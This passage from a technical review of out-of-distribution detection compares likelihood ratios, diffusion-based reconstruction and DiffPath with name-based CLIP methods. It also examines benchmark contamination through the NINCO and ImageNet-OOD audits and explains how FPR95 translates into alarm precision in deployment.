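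Image complexity is compatible with either view because it only describes which images get high likelihoods. But the two views lead to different fixes. If the models are at fault, better training could eventually make the plain likelihood work, whereas if the typicality account is right, the score itself has to change.

### Likelihood ratios and the background model

Zhang and colleagues also argue that typicality is an arbitrary standard. If a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is tossed 100 times, the most probable sequence is all heads, which is almost a trillion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. A typicality test rejects the all-heads sequence and accepts those with 75 heads, although replacing one of the accepted sequences with all heads would give a set of the same size with a higher total probability.

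Most people would still find 100 heads suspicious, because they can think of a coin with two heads. A likelihood ratio builds such an alternative into the score. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train one model $p_\theta$ on the normal data and a background model $p_{\theta_0}$ on damaged copies of it, and compute

$$\text{LLR}(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x)$$

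A low ratio indicates an outlier. The damage replaces a random share of the pixels or letters, usually 10% to 20%. This destroys the patterns that distinguish the known classes but preserves general statistics, such as the amount of empty background. Both models capture those statistics about equally well, so their effects largely cancel in the ratio.

Ren and colleagues developed the method for identifying bacteria from short pieces of DNA, where an estimated 60% to 80% of sequences come from bacteria nobody has identified yet. A sequence's likelihood depends heavily on its share of the letters G and C, which varies between groups of bacteria. Suppose a sequence from an unknown bacterium has a log-likelihood of −330 and one from a known bacterium has −335, so the unknown one looks more normal. If the background model gives the unknown sequence −332 and the known one −345, the log-likelihood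 ratios are 2 and 10, so the known sequence now correctly looks more normal.

| Known data | Outliers | Likelihood AUROC | Likelihood ratio AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Handwritten digits | 8.9% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 9.5% | 93.1% |
| 10 classes of bacteria found before 2011 | 60 classes found after 2016 | 62.6% | 75.5% |

The bacteria test is the most realistic of the three and shows the smallest gain. Known and unknown bacteria are mixed across the same family tree, so many of the outliers are close to known classes, and detection improved with genetic distance from those classes. Ren and colleagues also chose their settings using some real outliers, which for the DNA test were 60 classes discovered between 2011 and 2016. They report that simulated outliers can replace the real ones.

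Choosing a background model implicitly assumes what the outliers look like. By a standard result in statistics, the ratio of two probabilities is the best possible test when the outliers come from the distribution in the denominator. Ren and colleagues' denominator describes damaged normal data. The complexity correction uses the same formula with a file compressor as the background model, so its denominator describes images in general. NegLabel's score has a similar form, with dictionary words in place of the background model.

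A background model that describes the wrong outliers will make the test less effective. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* that methods trained with perturbed inputs as outliers fail on certain outlier sets. Zhang and colleagues proved that any score, even one based on a perfect model of the normal data, does no better than guessing on some outliers.

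### Fine-tuned and base language models

For text, a developer may already have both models. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) uses a language model fine-tuned on the known kind of text as $p_\theta$ and the original pretrained model as the background:

$$S(x) = \log p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \log p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

Suppose a bank has fine-tuned a language model on questions about cash management. The question "What time is it?" might have a log-likelihood of −12 under the fine-tuned model and −11 under the base model. A longer question about moving money between two business accounts might have −38 under the fine-tuned model and −62 under the base model. Judged by the fine-tuned model's likelihood alone, the question about time looks more normal, because it is short and common. The log of the ratio between the two likelihoods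 is −1 for the question about time and 24 for the banking question, so by this measure the banking question looks more normal.

The paper reports surprisingly good detection across various scenarios, with no training beyond the fine-tuning. It also uses the ratio to decide whether a general or a specialised model should answer a question. The base model represents text in general, so the method should work best on plainly off-topic requests. A mortgage question shares much of its vocabulary with cash management, so fine-tuning probably makes it more likely too, which would make it harder to detect.

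### Reconstruction from many noise levels

Reconstruction methods detect outliers without using likelihoods. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it, and the detector flags images that are reconstructed poorly. The length of the code is hard to choose, because if it is too short, even normal images are reconstructed poorly, and if it is too long, outliers are reconstructed well too.

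A diffusion model lets the developer vary this limit after training. Graham and colleagues train one on the normal data, add noise to a test image and use the model to remove it. The model restores almost any image if they add only a little noise, but if the noise leaves nothing of the original, it generates a new image of the kind it was trained on. At intermediate noise levels, a model trained on faces tends to restore a face correctly but change a house number.

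Graham and colleagues reconstruct each image from 100 noise levels. They compare each reconstruction with the original twice, once pixel by pixel and once using features from an image network, which match human judgements of similarity better. They then express each of the 200 differences relative to its usual value on normal validation images and average the results. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the known data.

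| Outliers | Autoencoder | Diffusion, one noise level | Diffusion, 100 noise levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 3.2% | 37.8% | 97.9% |
| Celebrity faces | 75.3% | 60.2% | 68.5% |
| CIFAR-10 pictures upside down | 50.1% | 54.2% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10 pictures mirrored | 49.9% | 50.5% | 50.5% |

Like the likelihood, the autoencoder failed on house numbers because the pictures are simple, and simple pictures are easy to reconstruct. Using many noise levels fixed this, but the version with one level compared only pixels, so the second similarity measure may explain part of the improvement. The 50.5% for mirrored pictures is not a flaw, because mirroring a picture doesn't change its class. The method is weak on faces, where the plain autoencoder did better.

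Outliers are much harder to detect when the normal data is varied. AUROC was 99.0% with faces as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, but 68.5% when the two were swapped. A model that has learned to restore CIFAR-10's ten kinds of object and their surroundings can probably restore many other things as well.

The method is also slow. With 100 sampling steps, the 100 reconstructions need 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 runs of the network for each image. If each run took 10 milliseconds and the runs were done one at a time, one image would take about 50 seconds.

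### Denoising paths and later diffusion methods

Diffusion models also give likelihoods, but these too can be higher for outliers than for normal data. Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, used the likelihood from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 to detect images of house numbers and got an AUROC of 9.1%. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) links such likelihoods to image complexity and corrects them by comparing the part of the likelihood that comes from low noise levels with the total.

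Heng and colleagues' own method, DiffPath, follows the path along which a diffusion model turns an image into noise. At each time $t$, the model's output $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ determines how fast the image is changing. DiffPath measures how much this output changes from one step to the next, which indicates how sharply the path bends:

$$C(x) = \sqrt{\sum_t \left\lVert \frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_{t+\Delta t},\,t+\Delta t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\Delta t}\right\rVert^2}$$

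The method measures the speed or bending of each known image's diffusion path and flags a test image if its value is rare among them. Using a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, Heng and colleagues distinguished CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with an AUROC of 85.6% for speed and 96.5% for bending, computed on the training sets of both datasets. The model had never trained on CIFAR-10, so a developer with a new list of classes only has to measure new paths, not train another diffusion model.

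The theory behind the score is weaker than this result. Heng and colleagues support it with two Gaussian distributions whose path measurements depend on how far each centre lies from zero. They conclude that the measurements should separate as the distributions move apart, but two centres at equal distances from zero in opposite directions give identical measurements, however far apart they are. Different kinds of image could therefore share a value of $C$. A larger version of DiffPath combines speed and bending to get more information.

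Recent methods use other signals from the same models. *EigenScore* (2025) uses the covariance of the denoiser's estimate, which describes the model's uncertainty about the clean image. In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) point out that a diffusion model may reconstruct outliers at least as accurately as normal images. Their method combines the reconstruction error with a measure of how sensitive the network's internal features are, and needs no extra training. They report an average AUROC about 6 points above the strongest baselines with much less computation per image, and the best results so far on near outliers and high-resolution images. This is the strongest claim among the recent diffusion methods, and it addresses the two main weaknesses of Graham and colleagues' detector.

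### Compared with proposed outliers

Generative detectors and proposed outliers need different things from the developer and tend to miss different inputs.

| Approach | What the developer needs | Network runs per input | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier names with CLIP | Class names that CLIP can match to images | One | Outliers that no name on the list fits |
| Training on generated examples | Labelled data and a generator that covers the field | One | Outliers unlike the generated ones |
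| Likelihood ratio | Normal data and a suitable background model | Two models, one run each | Near outliers, and those the background model doesn't describe |
| Diffusion reconstruction | Normal data | 5,050 in Graham and colleagues' setup | Outliers that the model can restore |
| DiffPath | Normal data and an existing diffusion model | One for each step of a path | Outliers whose paths look normal |

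A list of class names seems safer than a generative model for detecting a steam locomotive among images of the ten everyday classes. Images of locomotives share metal surfaces, straight edges and sky with images of garbage trucks and container ships, and Nalisnick and colleagues concluded in 2018 that their generative models seemed to capture such low-level statistics rather than meaning.

Generative detectors also model everything in an image, including its style. A reconstruction-based detector is therefore likely to flag a pencil sketch of a garbage truck as abnormal. This sensitivity is usually a drawback but can be useful in medical imaging. Unlike detectors based on a network's features, reconstruction-based detectors can also show which regions of an image are abnormal. *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* used this to locate the abnormal regions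 that had caused a liver segmentation model to fail.

Published scores don't show which approach detects more outliers. Graham and colleagues compared their detector only with other generative and reconstruction methods, while EOE, NegLabel and Dream-OOD were compared with methods based on classifiers or CLIP. Fort and colleagues' experiment with the added word "number" used the same pair of datasets as Graham and colleagues, CIFAR-10 and house numbers, but the two scores aren't comparable because CLIP had far more training data and was given the right word. For text, CoNAL's experiments predate the test of fine-tuned language models.

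Ren and colleagues came closest to directly comparing the likelihood ratio with classifiers trained on artificial outliers. They trained the background model on damaged data and used the same kind of data as outliers for the classifiers. The likelihood ratio did better on both clothing images and DNA. But the DNA classifiers were convolutional networks and the generative model was an LSTM, a network that reads one letter at a time, so the difference could come partly from the networks. Damaged DNA is also a much cruder stand-in for an unseen class than a name or picture from a modern generator. A fair test would give both approaches the same normal data and the same pretrained network, and measure performance on near outliers separately.

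Generative detectors have the clearest advantage when nobody can usefully name or draw the outliers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) trains a diffusion model on the three-dimensional structures of molecular complexes and scores each complex using measurements along the model's noising paths. These measurements also predicted which complexes a separate model would make errors on, before that model had processed them. A language model could list unfamiliar molecules, but their names alone wouldn't give a detector the three-dimensional structures it needs.

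## Test outliers that were not outliers: the NINCO audit

Published scores also depend on whether the test outliers are outliers. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked this for ImageNet-1K by looking at the images, in *In or Out?*. In three of the eleven test sets they examined, more than half of the images showed a known class.

The NINCO audit counted an image as an outlier only if it contained no object from any of the thousand known classes, even in the background. It covered 400 random images from each set and ignored the unclear ones, which made up at most 6.7%.

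| Test set | Images showing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| C-OOD | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% |
| 360 open-set classes | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 2.5% |

Some of these images come from categories that overlap with a known class. Places, for example, has categories for hayfields and cornfields, and hay and corn are ImageNet-1K classes. Other images show a known object by accident. The "striped" pictures in Textures often show a zebra, and pictures of table knives often include a plate. Comparing lists of names can't catch these accidents. Even after other researchers had removed four overlapping categories from Textures, such as "honeycombed", 20% of the remaining images showed a known class.

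Places and Textures are two of the four test sets usually averaged to give ImageNet-1K results for MCM, EOE, NegLabel and SynOOD. SUN, another of the four, wasn't part of the audit. *OODD* (2025), which extends MCM and NegLabel with a dictionary that changes during use, still reports its results on these four sets.

### How a correct detector loses points

Suppose a test set contains 100 supposed outliers, but 60 of them show a known object, a similar share to Places. Two detectors each accept 95% of ordinary photographs of known classes. Detector A also detects known objects in the background, while detector B usually misses them.

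| | Accepted, of 60 with known objects | Accepted, of 40 real outliers | Measured FPR95 | FPR95 on real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 57 | 0 | 57% | 0% |
| Detector B | 15 | 10 | 25% | 25% |

Detector A catches every real outlier, yet its measured FPR95 is more than twice B's. This is because the test counts A's 57 correct acceptances as errors and B's 45 wrong rejections as correct.

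In one such case from the audit, a picture shows a flying fox, a bat that isn't a known class, in front of oranges, which are a known class. A Vision Transformer, a strong image classifier, recognised the oranges and accepted the picture, which counted as an error. The weaker ResNet-50 classified the bat as a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that it rejected the picture, which counted as a success.

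Bitterwolf and colleagues measured a Vision Transformer's FPR95 before and after removing the images with known objects. They used the softmax score and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, relative to the usual spread.

| Test set | Score | All images | Known objects removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | Softmax | 59.5% | 39.9% |
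| Places | Mahalanobis | 58.3% | 32.0% |
| Species | Softmax | 66.2% | 40.7% |
| Species | Mahalanobis | 49.5% | 16.3% |

The two scores look equally good on the full Places sample, but Mahalanobis is 8 points ahead on the cleaned sample, so contamination had hidden most of its advantage.

A very low FPR95 on Places, such as SynOOD's 12.12%, is therefore suspicious. If 59.5% of the images show a known class, SynOOD must have rejected at least 47 of the roughly 60 known-class images in every 100, or about four in five. Part of its large improvement over NegLabel, which scored 35.59%, may come from rejecting images of hay and seashores that it should have accepted. A developer may not mind rejecting a scene with a known object in one corner, depending on how they define an outlier, but a hayfield shows the known class "hay" under any definition.

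### Building a clean set by hand

Bitterwolf and colleagues then built NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects". It has 5,879 images in 64 classes. Thirty-five come from Species, seven from a food dataset and the rest from other collections and websites. The researchers inspected every image themselves, with a classifier's top five predictions on screen to remind them of the thousand known classes. They removed an image if an object from a known class was even partly visible or if they were in doubt.

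The NINCO audit also applied the class names strictly. The ImageNet-1K class for orangutans gives the Latin name of only the Bornean species, but it also includes the plain word "orangutan", so a Sumatran orangutan can't serve as an outlier. A northern elephant seal can serve as one because the sea lion class doesn't cover it.

Bitterwolf and colleagues did not choose NINCO's classes at random, and they say nobody can sample randomly from everything that might turn up. They therefore recommend reporting results for each class separately. Their best detector, a Vision Transformer pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K and scored by Mahalanobis distance, had an average FPR95 of 27.5%. But it accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it confused with sea lions, 84% of doughnuts, which it confused with bagels, and none of the California pitcher plants.

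The CLIP methods accepted more than twice as many of NINCO's outliers as the best detector did. MCM accepted 79.8% with a standard version of CLIP and 67.1% with a larger one, and NegRefine accepted 61.96%. EOE accepted about as many as an ordinary ResNet-50 with the softmax score, which accepted 72.4%. A developer who has labelled photographs of the known classes may do much better with a well-pretrained classifier than with CLIP and a list of outlier names.

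The rankings of methods and classifiers also changed on NINCO. With the best Vision Transformer, the top method on the older sets was ViM, which measures how far features deviate from the directions common in training. On NINCO, Mahalanobis distance ranked first, and a variant called relative Mahalanobis rose from sixth to second. When classifiers were compared using the softmax score, two transformers that started from CLIP led on the older sets, but ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, beat them on NINCO.

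NINCO differs from the older sets in both its classes and its cleanliness, so either could explain these changes. Results on cleaned samples of the older sets help to separate the two causes. On those samples, ViM and Mahalanobis tie at 22.4% and relative Mahalanobis is third at 25.5%, so removing known objects probably accounts for much of the first change. But one of the CLIP-based transformers still leads ConvNeXt, by 37.3% to 38.6%, so the reversal on NINCO probably comes from its selection of classes.

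### ImageNet-OOD: new classes without a new style

Even if no test outlier belongs to a known class, a detector can score well by picking up differences unrelated to class. Outliers from a different website, for example, may differ in framing, lighting or resolution. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) took the outliers for *ImageNet-OOD* from ImageNet-21K instead, whose images went through the same collection process as ImageNet-1K's.

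They removed every class that is broader or narrower than a known one, such as "frozen dessert", which overlaps with ice cream. They also removed all living things, because the WordNet categories behind ImageNet are unreliable for them. For example, "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle but isn't listed as a parent of "cattle". They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the known ones, and 6 hours reviewing the images. This left 31,807 images in 637 classes. The final review can't have been as thorough as NINCO's, and the set lacks the unfamiliar animals that make up much of NINCO, so the two tests complement each other.

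Yang and colleagues tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives the average AUROC for six of the scores. OpenImage-O is the fairly clean set from the audit, but its images come from another source. In the last column, the normal inputs are sketches of known classes, and the outliers are photographs from ImageNet-OOD.

| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD against sketches |
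|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 84.6% | 79.8% | 46.4% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 39.9% |
| MaxLogit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 41.0% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 38.0% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 31.8% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 41.8% |

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B beats the 2016 softmax score by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD it is slightly worse than softmax, and no method gains a full point. A possible reason is in the last column, where every value is below 50%. The detectors usually rate a photograph of an unseen class as more normal than a sketch of a known one, and the newer scores do this more often than softmax.

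Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, a known class. The classifier still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence. Before the zoom, ViM scored the picture as more normal than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. After the zoom, that figure fell to 61.6%.

MaxLogit's small gain over softmax came from giving higher scores to known images that the classifier had misclassified. It ranked the unseen classes about the same as softmax did. The higher scores raise AUROC, but a developer who wants to catch the classifier's mistakes would prefer low scores for those images.

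These findings cover scores added to an ordinary classifier. Yang and colleagues didn't test CLIP with outlier names or classifiers trained on generated images, so we don't know whether EOE or Dream-OOD would keep their gains here. There is more reason for concern about Dream-OOD, because it builds on the energy score and its results already seemed to depend on how researchers resized the pictures. NINCO and ImageNet-OOD are available for such a test, and *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes both among its datasets.

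### Whether the models had already seen the outliers

The training data for both CLIP and Stable Diffusion surely includes pictures of steam locomotives. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) calls this information leakage and warns that methods which teach CLIP the meaning of "no" or "not" may recognise outliers from the training data instead of inferring that something doesn't belong. It recommends testing on specialised images, such as pathology slides and satellite photographs.

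The usual reply is that broad prior knowledge is the reason to use CLIP. It also fits the definition by class names that Ming and colleagues and Ansari and colleagues use. This reply is convincing for a developer whose outliers will be everyday objects, because CLIP's prior knowledge will cover those too. It doesn't justify expecting the same score on pathology slides, or treating better performance than a classifier trained only on ImageNet-1K as evidence of a better detection method. The reply also addresses only prior knowledge of the classes. If the test photographs themselves were in the training data, the score could be too high even for everyday objects.

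Bitterwolf and colleagues tested whether exposure to the test classes during pretraining helps ordinary classifiers. Of NINCO's 64 classes, 55 overlap with ImageNet-21K and 9 don't. If pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped mainly through exposure, it should help more on the 55, but they saw no substantial difference. The table gives the average reduction in FPR95, calculated from their results for seven kinds of network with and without this pretraining.

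| Score | 55 overlapping classes | 9 other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 13.9 points | 7.1 points |
| Mahalanobis | 13.5 points | 21.2 points |

The softmax results fit an exposure effect, but the Mahalanobis results go in the opposite direction. With only nine classes in one group, neither difference is strong evidence. Still, exposure clearly doesn't guarantee detection. A Vision Transformer using ImageNet-21K's own classes labelled 92% of the Galápagos fur seals as fur seals, but the best detector almost always accepted them as known.

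No one seems to have directly measured exposure for CLIP or the image generators. *COOkeD* (2025) provides indirect evidence. It found that CLIP was very poor at detecting near outliers in domains unfamiliar to it, and that a small ResNet-18 trained on texture images did significantly better there. CLIP's results therefore depend on what it learned in pretraining, but textures also differ from everyday photographs in other ways. A cleaner test would compare CLIP's results on photographs of products that appeared after its training with its results on similar older products, much like SynOE-OD's test with deleted names.

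### Settings chosen on the test outliers

Results can also look too good because researchers chose a method's settings by looking at the test results. Suppose ten settings all have a true FPR95 of 30%, and each measurement has an independent random error of about 2 points. The lowest of the ten measurements will average about 27%, although that setting is no better than the rest. Settings may also suit the particular outliers in the test, and a larger test set doesn't remove that error.

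This doubt applies to EOE's penalty weight, NegLabel's phrase "The nice …", and the results from the Llama prompts that named the test subject.

Researchers can reduce the problem by tuning on separate outliers. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) follows the OpenOOD rules and chooses settings on a held-out validation set of known images and outliers. This protects the test set, but a developer without outliers can't do the same. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) instead tunes on simulated sets of known data and outliers. It points out that earlier substitutes, such as slightly altered known images, have their own setting to choose. It also reports that nobody had systematically compared the ways of tuning without real outliers, so the size of the effect across methods was still unknown in early 2026.

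Another defence is that good settings should carry over to new tests, and NegLabel's partly do. It lowered FPR95 by 18.5 points compared with MCM on its original four test sets. In Ansari and colleagues' tests on NINCO, which played no part in NegLabel's design, the reduction was 10.6 points. The smaller gain could come from tuning, contamination in the original sets or harder outliers, but most of the benefit can't be an artefact of the settings.

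### What a score means in use

Even a trustworthy FPR95 is a poor guide to what share of alarms will be correct. Suppose a detector has an FPR95 of 30% and receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are outliers. It accepts 30 of the outliers and flags the other 70. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 known inputs, which adds 495 false alarms. Only 70 of its 565 alarms, or about one in eight, are correct.

The result depends heavily on how common outliers are.

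| Outliers among 10,000 inputs | Caught | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | about 500 | 1.4% |
| 100 | 70 | 495 | 12.4% |
| 1,000 | 700 | 450 | 60.9% |
| 5,000 | 3,500 | 250 | 93.3% |

A better detector hardly helps when outliers are rare. With 100 outliers, a detector with a perfect FPR95 of 0% would raise 100 correct alarms and still raise 495 false ones, so only one alarm in six would be right. These figures also assume that known inputs look the same in use as they did when the developer set the threshold. If a new camera frames objects more tightly, as in the ostrich example, the false alarm rate could rise well above 5%.

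A stricter threshold for raising an alarm may help more. If the detector keeps 99% of known inputs, false alarms fall from 495 to 99. If it still catches 40 of the 100 outliers, more than one alarm in four is correct, though it now misses 60 outliers instead of 30. FPR95 doesn't show how many outliers a detector catches at the 99% threshold, so a developer who expects few outliers has to measure that separately.
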